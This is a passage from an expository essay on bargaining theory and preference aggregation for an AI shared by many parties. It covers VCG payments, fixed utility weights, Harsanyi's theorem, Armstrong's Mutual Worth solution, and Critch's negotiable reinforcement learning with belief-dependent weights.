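This brings back the problem of the majority that barely cares. Suppose 51% of labelers value a feature at 0.01 and 49% value it at −1. The average is about −0.48, but the median is 0.01, so the AI adopts the feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best total as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. But the proof relies on the median getting close to the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are this lopsided, however many people take part.

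*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in ordinary RLHF. The usual model assumes that someone with a slight preference for an answer picks it a little more than half the time, while someone with a strong preference nearly always does. A labeler can therefore exaggerate by picking an answer more consistently than her preference warrants. If labelers can control only which answer they favour, not how strongly they appear to favour it, training approaches a strategyproof form of issue-by-issue voting. The remaining difference shrinks exponentially as people's choices become more decisive.

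### Paying for honesty

Payments can discourage lying while still taking into account how strongly people feel. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss her report causes everyone else. In the example with detail and warmth, the first labeler gains 1/4 by lying, but the other labeler loses 1/2. If the first labeler must pay that 1/2, she is better off telling the truth. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this idea to systems that learn from comparisons.

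Other schemes pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these schemes can encourage honest answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check the answers directly. Influence can also serve as the reward. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a method truthful if, over the whole period, each worker gets more influence or payment by being honest than by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind that gives more weight to labelers who prove accurate. Weighting people by accuracy makes sense for questions with a right answer, but it is less clear what accuracy would mean when people disagree about an AI's goals.

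Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical. VCG also measures the strength of a preference by what someone would pay, so a billionaire's whim could count for more than a poor person's most urgent need. And payments deter lying only if people still care about the money afterwards. Someone who expects the AI to control all the world's resources might give up everything he owns to choose its goals.

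## Setting the weights once for many decisions

So far the parties have mostly bargained over a single decision. An AI that acts for many people would go on making decisions for years, and its designers could apply a bargaining rule to each decision separately or use it once at the start to fix how much each person counts. The two approaches can give very different results, because applying a rule separately to each decision can waste a lot overall even if it wastes nothing in any single decision.

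Suppose Ada and Ben face two decisions, each with a fallback of (0, 0). In the first, the AI can give Ada up to 10 or Ben up to 1, or toss a weighted coin. In the second, it can give Ada up to 1 or Ben up to 10. The Nash rule gives them (5, 0.5) in the first decision and (0.5, 5) in the second, or 5.5 each in total. If they agree beforehand to give their utilities equal weight and maximise the sum, Ada gets everything in the first decision, Ben gets everything in the second, and they end up with 10 each. (These numbers, like the others in this section unless a source is named, are illustrations.)

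Each Nash bargain is efficient on its own, since any change to it would hurt Ada or Ben. Together they are wasteful because the two decisions have different terms of trade. In the first decision, Ada gains 10 units for every unit Ben gives up, and in the second, Ben gains 10 for every unit Ada gives up. If Ben gives up 0.1 in the first and Ada gives up 0.1 in the second, each gains 1 and loses 0.1. They can repeat this swap until Ada has all of the first decision and Ben has all of the second.

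The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives them 5.5 each, and the egalitarian rule, which requires equal gains in each decision, gives them only about 1.8. The problem comes from applying the rules to each decision separately. If Ada and Ben treat the two decisions as one package and apply the Nash rule to the totals, they get 10 each. This is difficult for an AI because nobody can list its future decisions in advance.

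### Deciding before the coin lands

Armstrong considered players who don't yet know which game they will play. In his example, a coin toss decides which of two players can win an aircraft carrier, while the other can win only small change. If they wait for the toss and then use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the lucky player gets a 50% chance of the carrier, so each player's chance before the toss is 25%. If they agree before the toss that whoever can win the carrier gets it for certain, each player's chance is 50%.

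His general conclusion is that players who face an unknown game, or a known series of independent games, should first choose a positive number θ and then maximise

u₁ + θu₂

in every game, with an extra rule for ties. On a curved frontier, this sum is highest at the point where the first player would have to give up θ units for one more unit to the second. If θ is the same in every game, the terms of trade are the same everywhere and no profitable swap remains. If the terms differ between two games, both players can gain by a swap like Ada and Ben's.

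A commenter replied that this doesn't show a flaw in the usual rules, because a bargain struck after the toss is Pareto optimal given what the players know by then, even though it isn't optimal given what they knew before the toss. Armstrong largely agreed, and said that the rules are efficient for a single game but not as parts of a larger one. An AI's decisions are parts of a larger game, so his point seems to apply to them.

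### One scale for everybody

With more than two parties, it isn't enough for each pair to settle on a number and keep to it. Armstrong imagines three players who meet in pairs. Players 1 and 2 maximise u₁ + θ₁₂u₂, players 2 and 3 maximise u₂ + θ₂₃u₃, and players 3 and 1 maximise u₃ + θ₃₁u₁. He proves that the overall outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if

θ₁₂ × θ₂₃ × θ₃₁ = 1.

Each θ works like an exchange rate. If we know how many dollars a pound buys and how many euros a dollar buys, we can work out how many euros a pound must buy. If the market rate is different, someone can profit by exchanging money through all three currencies and back.

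For example, suppose Ada and Ben trade utility one for one, as do Ben and Carol, but Carol and Ada trade one unit of Ada's utility for two of Carol's. The three rates multiply to 2. Now let Ada give up 0.03 in her game with Carol, who gains 0.06. Carol gives up 0.05 in her game with Ben, who gains 0.05. Ben gives up 0.04 in his game with Ada, who gains 0.04. Everyone is 0.01 better off, so the original outcome was inefficient. The amounts have to be small because the rates change as the players move along a curved frontier. When the rates multiply to 1, a unit traded around the circle comes back as exactly one unit, so nobody can gain without someone else losing.

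The same condition holds for longer circles of players. A hundred countries form 4,950 pairs, but for their agreements to waste nothing, they can choose only 99 rates freely, and those determine the rest. So everyone's utility has to be weighed on a single scale, even if nobody ever compared people's feelings.

The proof assumes that the frontiers are smooth and that a player's gains in one game don't affect the value of her gains in another. If a frontier has corners, inconsistent rates may do no harm, because a small change in the rate can leave the outcome at the same corner. One reader pointed out that economists have long known the underlying fact that Pareto optimality amounts to maximising a weighted sum, though he hadn't seen anyone apply it to bargaining in this way.

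### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi reached the weighted sum in 1955 by a different route, without mentioning repeated decisions. His theorem concerns a planner who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, state it with two conditions. The planner's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that she maximises expected utility. And whenever every member of the group is indifferent between two gambles, so is she. It follows that her utility function must be

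λ₀ + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where the λs are fixed numbers. If she also prefers whatever makes someone better off and no one worse off, she can give everyone a positive weight.

For both Ada and Ben, a compromise worth (5, 2) is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 4), so the planner must be indifferent between them too. Since she maximises expected utility, she values the toss at the average of the two extremes, and must value the compromise the same. This holds for every other mixture, so she cannot value a compromise more than the average of the extremes it lies between. Her utility must therefore rise linearly with Ada's and with Ben's, which makes it a weighted sum of the two.

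Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag, but later authors repaired it in several ways and the result isn't in doubt. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, concludes that "the only sane way" is "to give everyone importance weights". That seems too strong, since someone might reject one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't indicate what the weights should be.

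### Whether an arbitrator may prefer a coin toss

The usual reason for rejecting Harsanyi's conditions is fairness. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash rule requires her to toss a coin, and to strictly prefer the toss to giving the item to either person outright. But if she maximises expected utility, she values the toss at the average of the two allocations, which can't be higher than both. She can be indifferent between all three options, but she can't strictly prefer the toss to both allocations. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same problem. Peitler and Schlag call the conflict well known, and extend it to any rule that always gives people in symmetrical positions equal expected utility.

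Many people would say so much the worse for expected utility, because tossing the coin is plainly fairer than just handing the item to Ada. Peitler gives three replies:

- People may care about the procedure. Ben might mind losing a public toss less than being passed over, and Ada might enjoy the item more if he had a chance. A public toss then really is a better outcome for both of them, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. To test the intuition properly, we should imagine that she tosses the coin in secret.
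- A toss is the obvious way to break a tie, and nothing stops an indifferent arbitrator from using one.
- A toss keeps a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes that she is unbiased.

The first reply is persuasive, since a secret toss does seem to lose most of its appeal. The second covers less than it appears to, because it applies only to exact ties. If Ada's weighted utility for the item is even slightly higher than Ben's, she gets it for certain. The third is weaker when the arbitrator is an AI, because people who distrust its designers can't assume that it is unbiased.

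That result is easier to accept over many decisions. Suppose that each time the AI can satisfy only Ada or Ben, and each one's potential gain is a random number between 0 and 1. Under the Nash rule, they toss a coin every time, and each gains 0.25 per decision on average. With equal weights, the AI satisfies whoever would gain more, and each gains 0.33 on average. In a single decision, Ada has a 50% chance of doing worse with equal weights than with the toss, if the toss is counted as worth half her potential gain. This chance falls to about 17% over ten decisions and about 0.1% over a hundred.

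However, this depends on the luck evening out. If one decision, such as the choice of the AI's successor, matters more than all the rest together, winning the others won't make up for losing it. And if Ben belongs to a small group whose wishes always conflict with those of a larger one, he may lose every time under equal weights. Like Buchanan and Tullock's argument for accepting majority votes, the argument for fixed weights is strongest for people who expect to be on different sides of different questions.

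### Keeping to the weights after bad luck

Suppose the coin has landed and the other player has the chance of the aircraft carrier. You agreed beforehand to let him have all of it, but now you would do better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the discussion of Armstrong's result, the same commenter asked why you should keep to the agreement. He argued that people constructed fairness so that those with different aims could cooperate, and asked why they shouldn't strike a new bargain if new information suggests one. Otherwise, one party's only reason to cooperate may be a promise from his "younger and more ignorant days".

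Armstrong replies that he never assumed people should keep to their plans. He asked only which plans are Pareto optimal before the toss, and those turn out to be the plans that the players carry out whichever way the coin lands. Economists call such plans dynamically consistent because the people who made them still follow them at each later step. If both players know that the loser will reopen the question, each can expect only a quarter of a carrier, even before the toss. So at that point both would prefer to be unable to reopen it.

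Peitler describes a similar condition from another economist, Baris, who adapted it from Roger Myerson. Suppose an arbitrator doesn't yet know what the options will be, so she plans for each possibility. The condition is that the average result of her plan should equal the result of applying her rule to the average of the possible sets of options. The Nash rule doesn't meet this condition. If a coin toss decides which of Ada and Ben's two decisions they face, applying the rule after the toss gives them 2.75 each on average, but applying it to the averaged options gives them 5.

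The commenter suggested one reply to his own objection, which is that new information may change our tactics without changing our idea of what is fair. The AI would then respond to the coin by moving the carrier, but leave θ alone. He compared this to the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The comparison is helpful but loose, because Rawls's veil hides people's wealth, talents and aims from them, whereas Armstrong's players know all of these and are ignorant only of the games to come. Rawls also expected people behind the veil to protect whoever ended up worst off, not to maximise a sum.

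In practice, a rich country that agrees on weights today knows that it is rich, and will ask for weights that suit it. It also has some idea of the decisions ahead. The less people know about those decisions, the closer they come to Armstrong's case, which is a reason to settle the weights early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* makes a similar point about deals that are feasible only before or early in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, because they depend on later outcomes being uncertain. It cautiously favours letting private parties make such deals, but recommends more thought about safeguards and ways to void them.

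None of this gives the loser a motive to keep his word once he has lost. Cooperative game theory simply assumes that someone enforces agreements for free. An AI could come close to that, since it could go on applying the old weights without asking for anyone's renewed consent. This would also deprive holdouts of their power in later decisions, because there would be no later agreement for them to withhold. They would put all their effort into the first one instead. The people who lost could still try to damage the AI or replace it, and the longer the weights stayed in force, the more such people there might be. (Parties who disagree about the odds of the toss raise further questions about renegotiation.)

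### Where the weights could come from

One way to get the weights is to bargain over the whole future. Diffractor mentions a result closely related to Harsanyi's, that any Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, so we can work out from the outcome how much each person counted. Under the Nash rule, the exchange rate described earlier makes each person's weight proportional to 1 divided by her gain. At (5, 2), where Ada gains 5 and Ben gains 2, Ben's utility counts 2.5 times as much as Ada's.

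Designers could therefore estimate what the AI might achieve for everyone over its lifetime, apply the Nash rule once to those totals, and have the AI use the resulting weights from then on. If the rule gave Ada a total gain of 60 and Ben a total gain of 30, a unit of Ben's utility would count twice as much as a unit of Ada's in every decision. With these weights, both can expect more than their fallback, which other weights may not guarantee. But the weights depend on the fallback, so a threat that works when they are set affects everything the AI does afterwards.

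Another source is the 0-to-1 scale, which runs from each person's worst option to their best. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls the rule that adds up utilities on this scale "relative utilitarian". The rule doesn't require comparing people's feelings, and it never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Its recommendations depend on which options the scale covers, and Peitler and Schlag work out two versions. One rescales people's utilities for each decision, using only the options then available, while the other rescales them once, using every option that could ever come up in the setting.

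If the AI rescales for each decision separately, it brings back the original waste. In Ada and Ben's first decision, 10 for Ada and 1 for Ben both become 1, so the options tie. The same happens in the second. If the AI breaks ties by tossing a coin, they get 5.5 each on average. If it instead rescales once across both decisions, each person's best is 10, so their weights are equal and they get 10 each.

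Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to show how bad the first version can be. Five children are in a kindergarten. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the scale, losing one toy counts as much for each of the four as death does for the fifth, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers the possible death of each of the other four, a toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

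Peitler and Schlag recommend rescaling for each decision in bargaining, arguing that fairness there depends on what the parties can actually achieve. For policymakers who face one decision after another, they recommend rescaling once, to keep those decisions consistent over time. An AI with lasting goals seems much more like the policymaker. But someone then has to decide what the setting includes. If the designers add a possible future worth 200 to Ada, her everyday gains shrink on the scale, and the AI gives both decisions to Ben, for a total of (0, 11). Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice.

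### Weights that follow power

Armstrong has another objection to the 0-to-1 scale in *Gains from trade*. He calls it "a very silly one", although it had more good properties than any other weighting he and his colleagues had found. He imagines the New Republic, which commands a galaxy, meeting a slug that may own one leaf. If both sides' wishes count equally, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output will go towards pleasing the slug. Armstrong thinks the Republic would never accept this, and adds that the Republic represents the preferences of countless individuals.

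His alternative, the Mutual Worth solution, starts from the idea that what parties really offer each other in trade is influence over their decisions. So he measures how much each would gain from controlling the other's decisions completely. If dᵢ is party i's utility without a deal and mᵢ is what it would get with such control, the solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

The Republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug. Dividing the Republic's utility by this tiny gain gives it an enormous weight. The slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the Republic, so its utility gets a minute weight, and the Republic's wishes determine nearly everything.

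The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can use the same scale, but it picks the best outcome that gives both parties the same score, (h, h). The Mutual Worth solution picks the outcome (x, y) with the highest total. That total is at least 2h, so a party that is equally likely to be on either side can expect at least as much as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. However, the Mutual Worth solution can leave one party worse off than no deal would, for instance by picking (1/2, −1/4). Armstrong accepts this because a party that gains 1/2 half the time and loses 1/4 half the time still gains on average. On this scale, nobody can lose more than the most they could have gained, so the Republic risks at most the value of a leaf.

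His readers found cases where the rule gives strange results. Suppose Alice owns 1.01 units of resources and Carol owns 1, and each values resources in direct proportion to the amount. Alice would gain 1 from controlling Carol's decisions, and Carol would gain 1.01 from controlling Alice's, so Alice has a slightly higher weight and gets all 2.01 units. Suppose that before they bargain, someone offers to give Alice 1 more unit and Carol 1.02 more. Carol would then have 2.02 units to Alice's 2.01, and the rule would give everything to Carol, so Alice refuses the offer even though it would make both of them richer before the bargain. By the same logic, if Carol were slightly ahead, Alice would profit from burning a little of Carol's property.

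Armstrong replied that they should fix the starting point before the offer, because accepting it is one of Alice's decisions that Carol would value controlling. This might work for a single offer with a known date. It is much harder to apply to governments, which have been making decisions that affect their relative power for decades, and no year is an obvious starting point.

He also argued that all-or-nothing results are normal for a weighted sum when the frontier is straight. Utility functions already include people's dislike of risk, so he saw no further reason to prefer the middle of the line, and real frontiers are rarely straight for long. But curved utility functions cause another problem. In another reader's example, Alice and Bob own 1 unit each, and Bob gets little satisfaction from anything beyond that. He would gain only 0.1 from controlling Alice's decisions, while she would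 gain 1 from controlling his, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten and gives him 1.9 of the 2 units. This rewards him for having little use for what she owns, and a reader warned that people would change their own preferences to exploit it.

Armstrong agreed with a critic that someone who expects to meet either a slightly stronger party or a very weak one would prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. His defence of his own rule assumes that she knows nothing about whom she will meet. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, which was to satisfy powerful parties, because they usually know that they are powerful.

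Armstrong leaves open what happens when many parties meet at different times and merge their utility functions pair by pair, which he regards as the most important question about the rule. His condition on exchange rates suggests that this will cause problems. If Ada would gain 2 from controlling Ben's decisions, and every other such gain among Ada, Ben and Carol is 1, the three rates multiply to 2 and the pairwise deals waste value. Designers could avoid this by calculating all the weights at once, from what each person would gain by controlling everybody else. But then nearly everyone would gain nearly the whole world. If people valued resources in direct proportion to the amount, someone who owned 1% of the world would have a weight only about 1% higher than someone who owned nothing, and would have little more reason to accept the rule than if the weights were equal.

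## Agreements between people with different beliefs

The case for fixed weights assumes that everyone agrees about the odds. Armstrong's players, for example, both think the coin is fair. The founders of a shared AI would probably have different expectations about the future as well as different goals. If one government expects cheap fusion power within ten years and another doesn't, each will prefer an agreement that favours it if its own prediction comes true.

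In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that under a Pareto-optimal agreement between parties with different beliefs, the AI has to give more and more weight to the wishes of whichever party better predicts what the AI observes. Critch's larger aim was to make sharing an AI more attractive. If two nations can't agree on a joint system, they may race to build separate ones and have less time to make them safe.

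### A bet on the colour of a cake

Ada and Ben can stand in for the players in Critch's main example. They own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it equally between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Ada is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Ben is 90% sure it will look green. Each knows what the other thinks.

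If the robot always splits the cake, Ada and Ben get 20 each. Suppose they agree instead that Ada gets the whole cake if it looks red and Ben gets the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the agreement, because no fixed weights let Ada and Ben both expect 27. Let Ada's weight be r and Ben's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Ada is worth 30r, giving it all to Ben is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20, whatever the colour. Ada gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Ben gets it if r is below 1/3, and in between they share it. Critch also checks the ties. At r = 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it to Ben are worth the same, so the robot could let the colour decide, but Ada would still get at most 20.

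Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer might not affect any important decision either person would make alone, but it matters to whoever has to pay out the money.

### How the weights move

A policy is a complete plan for what the AI will do after every possible series of observations. Suppose the AI has taken actions a and observed o. Let P₁(o | a) be the probability that Ada's initial beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions, and let P₂(o | a) be the same for Ben. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, with each party judging it by their own beliefs, if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the AI always maximises

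w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[u₂].

Here E₁[u₁] is the utility that Ada would expect from the AI's next action, according to her own beliefs after the same observations. The AI therefore uses Ada's beliefs to judge what is good for Ada, and Ben's to judge what is good for Ben. If they have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. The result also holds for more than two parties. (Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other is better for both. If one starting weight is zero, there may still be a change that helps one party and costs the other nothing.)

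The proof has three steps:

1. The AI can choose between policies by lottery before it starts, so the earlier result about weighted sums applies: every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of what Ada expects and what Ben expects.
2. This sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary problem with a single decision-maker and a hidden coin, which lands heads with probability w₁. If it is heads, the world works as Ada believes and the goal is her utility. If it is tails, the same is true of Ben.
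3. A single decision-maker should update the probability of heads after each observation by Bayes's rule. This multiplies w₁ by P₁(o | a) and w₂ by P₂(o | a), which gives the formula.

Suppose the starting weights are equal, and that every day Ada gives rain a 90% chance while Ben gives it 10%. After one rainy day the weights stand at 9 to 1, and after three they stand at 729 to 1. The AI would then take 700 units of utility from Ben to give Ada one more. Nobody votes on this, because Ben accepted it when he signed the first agreement. A dry day would move the ratio back by a factor of nine. (These figures, and the variations on them below, are illustrations.)

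The weights can become very unequal even if neither party is a better forecaster. If each day has a 50% chance of rain, there is a 92% chance that after 100 days one of them will have at least 81 times the other's weight. The party with less weight may overtake the other later, but that won't help if the AI makes an irreversible decision on day 100. Small disagreements also add up. If Ada says 51%, Ben says 49% and Ada is right, the ratio of her weight to his will typically be about 3,000 to 1 after ten thousand days.

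Ada's skill at predicting rain doesn't make her wishes any better. Critch calls the imaginary coin a fiction and points out that it links facts to values in a way many people consider a mistake. The AI shifts the weights only because both parties wanted the bet. A sect that wants unbelievers to suffer would gain influence as quickly as anyone else if its forecasts were good.

### A robot on a frozen lake

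Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). It moves one square at a time across a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The researchers computed the policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample belief states.

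In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent started towards goal 2, but each success was mild evidence for the first party's belief that moves succeed with a probability of 100% rather than 80%. After eight successes, the ratio of the weights had changed by a factor of about six, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Under this rule, no later observation can raise a weight from zero, so it is very risky for a party to be certain. If the first party had given failure a chance of 1 in 1,000, the failed move would have changed the ratio by a factor of 200, and 24 successful moves would have been enough to reverse the change.

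Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward each losing party would expect as a run went on. From each point in the run, they simulated the agent 100 times in the world that the losing party believed in. In the first run, the second party continued to expect a high reward until the agent turned, when its estimate fell sharply. In the second run, the first party's estimate fell as soon as the move failed. The researchers warn that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". The parties in the experiment cannot do this, so it shows that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts but doesn't show whether the agreement would last.

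### Whether the bet is a good idea

Before they see the cake, Ada and Ben expect a total of 54 from their bet. The robot can give them at most 40 in total, so at least one of them must be wrong.

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a test for cases like this that doesn't require deciding whose beliefs are correct. A plan fails if another plan has a higher expected total utility under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. Whatever the probability of a red cake, the bet produces a total of 30 and an equal split produces 40, so the bet fails if the parties' utilities count equally.

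This is a strong objection to letting the weights shift, but it has limits. The test requires comparing different people's utilities, which many bargaining rules were designed to avoid. If Ada and Ben valued half a cake at exactly half of a whole one, the total would be the same with or without the bet, so the bet would pass the test. Even if the designers refused to include the bet in the agreement, Ada and Ben could make it privately.

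The bet also makes less sense if one of them knows more. Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and don't want to change their own as a result. If Ada has seen a weather forecast and Ben hasn't, he should want to learn from her rather than bet against her. Critch suggests parties might trade some of their weight for information, but his theorem doesn't cover such trades.

### Misstating beliefs

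Critch also warns that people may misreport their beliefs, for instance to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions will affect them. They may also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

In the cake example, there is another way to profit from pretending to hold a false belief. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Ben reports honestly, but Ada reports 50%, as if she had no idea about the colour. If the cake looks red, the weights are 5 to 1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, she has 36% of the total weight, which is just enough to make the robot split the cake. She now expects 29 instead of 27, and Ben expects only 18. This table shows what each expects according to their real beliefs, with Ada's number first.

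| | Ben is honest | Ben says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Ada says 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each person does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the robot always splits the cake, so they lose the bet they both wanted.

*Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about traders who share financial risks. In any non-trivial trade, strategic traders report beliefs that differ from their real ones, which makes the risk sharing less efficient. In equilibrium, though, their reports can differ from their real beliefs only up to a limit.

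Critch thinks an AI should probably try to learn people's beliefs from their behaviour, since most people couldn't write their beliefs down precisely. But people might then change their behaviour to mislead it. He also notes that the weights alone don't determine what the AI does when several outcomes tie, as they can on a straight frontier, and that the theorem treats the AI as separate from its surroundings. But a real AI might face copies or simulations of itself, and Critch worries that the parties could unwittingly choose a policy that makes such an AI vulnerable to extortion.

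### When the loser wants to reopen the deal

Losing doesn't always give someone a reason to quit immediately. If Ben still gives rain a 10% chance after three rainy days, he will think he has been unlucky and expect the weights to be equal again in about four days. He has more reason to object if he has changed his mind about the weather, or if the AI is about to make an important decision.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that bets make a contract more attractive only if the parties still honour it after the bets are settled. Suppose Ben can insist on new talks after the cake looks red, and nobody gets any cake if the talks fail. The Nash rule then gives each party half, so the bet is worthless from the start, as with Armstrong's aircraft carrier.

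Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, study two parties who can't commit themselves in advance. At the start of every period, the parties negotiate and can pay each other money, and then each chooses what to do. A weighted Nash rule divides what they gain by agreeing, compared with what would happen if they disagreed in that period. In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson call the result a contractual equilibrium, in which every negotiation ends as the Nash rule prescribes and neither party can gain by departing from the plan.

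If the parties disagree, neither pays the other, and they do whatever their last agreement specified for that case. In Miller and Watson's *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (2023), this fallback can depend on how the parties behaved in earlier periods, but not on who rejected the current offer. The fallback may be bad for both parties, as a strike is for workers and employers.

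The parties reach the same total in every negotiation, so the past affects only how they divide it, and only by changing the fallback. In the draft's example, effort costs a worker 1 and is worth 3 to her employer, so each period of work produces a gain of 2. If the worker has earned a reward, the fallback is that she makes no effort, and with equal bargaining power she gets half of the gain. If she has shirked, the fallback is that she works unpaid to earn better terms later, which leaves her with nothing overall. This difference gives her a reason to work if she values the next period at least half as much as this one.

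If she has only a tenth of the bargaining power, she must value the next period at least 83% as much as the current one. If the employer has all the power, she never works, however patient she is, because the employer would take the whole gain in every later negotiation. Without binding commitments, even very patient parties can therefore fall far short of what they could achieve.

Under a shared AI, Ada would similarly keep her winnings only if they changed what happens when talks fail. If the AI then shuts down, or everyone leaves to build their own, her good forecasts may gain her nothing in the next negotiation. But if the AI keeps using the shifted weights until both agree to change them, Ben has no leverage. As long as both still have some weight, the rest of the policy is already Pareto optimal by their updated beliefs, so he can't suggest a change that both would prefer.

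*Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen, 2020) analyses contracts that a court enforces until the parties replace them, so the existing contract is the fallback in each new negotiation. In one example, a manager and a worker agree on mild monitoring for now and intense monitoring from the next period on. When that period arrives, they sign a new contract with the same terms, so monitoring stays mild unless the talks fail. The founders of an AI could likewise agree on harsh default terms that they expect to soften every year.

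This is risky when people have different beliefs. Talks never fail in Miller and Watson's model, and they expect in their draft that explaining real failures would require something like overoptimism or private information. Parties who disagree about the future may well be overoptimistic about what they can get by holding out, and could end up under the harsh terms.

### What would make the agreement bind

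*Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) defines a contract as an agreement intended to be enforced, and notes that almost all contracts rely partly on outside enforcement and partly on the parties' own incentives. A court might not be able to compel a government that controls the AI's data centre, in which case the AI itself would have to enforce the agreement. It could do this with fixed weights, provided that neither side could change it or switch it off alone and both could check that it was running the agreed policy.

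The loser must also have no better option than staying. Critch's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't take the parties' fallbacks into account. Even if both parties expect to beat their fallback when they sign, one of them may fall below it later, as Ben does when he gets no cake. Suppose either of them could always leave with something worth 10, and the robot could also cut the cake into a piece worth 25 for the winner and one worth 10 for the loser. Both would then expect 23.5 at the start, which is less than they would expect from the full bet but more than they would get from an equal split, and the loser would have no reason to leave.

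Making the agreement binding also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a rain gauge jams and reports rain every day, Ada's weight will keep growing relative to Ben's unless his beliefs allowed for such a fault. After three false readings, she has 729 times his weight and a good reason to oppose repairing the gauge, which she can block if any change needs both parties' consent. The same could happen if the AI had recorded someone's wishes incorrectly, or if people came to reject their original values, as in the example of the ancient Greeks. But if either party can stop the AI alone, the loser can become a holdout.

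People can limit the damage by agreeing that nobody's weight can fall below some minimum. With a minimum of 40%, the robot would always split the cake, and each of them would expect 20 rather than 27, which leaves both worse off by their own beliefs. By Brunnermeier and colleagues' test, however, the minimum is an improvement, so it will appeal most to people who already doubt that such bets are worth making.

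The founders could also let an independent body correct faults without reopening the starting weights. The current weights depend only on those starting weights, the parties' initial beliefs and the record of actions and observations, so the body could delete the false readings and recalculate the current weights. Ben would have a reason to blame every rainy reading on a fault, so the body would need to examine the gauge, preferably without knowing whom a correction would favour. It could not undo any irreversible action the AI took while the weights were wrong.

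## Tests with people, learning agents and language models

Besides building the robot on the frozen lake, researchers have asked people to judge compromises, paired learning agents that follow different fairness rules, and used bargaining rules to train AI models. The parties in these studies nearly always want things for themselves rather than harm to others, so the studies are better evidence about ordinary conflicts of interest than about spoilers.

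### What people call the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the compromises picked by the Nash rule or by the sum. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit. One reduced it by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another reduced it by $51 for every group. The first had the larger total, 203 to 153, but the second had the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

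In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, measured in dollars, days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life. With equal groups and only these amounts, the two rules disagree, apart from ties, only when the choice is between 51 for everyone and 101 for two groups with 1 for the third. So the main test was whether people prefer 51 for everyone in that choice.

Some participants also saw charts. One showed the total benefit as the area of its bars. The other showed the benefits to the three groups as the length, width and height of a box, so the box's volume was their product. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and a random guess would match a given rule 33% of the time.

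| Charts shown | Chose the Nash rule's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
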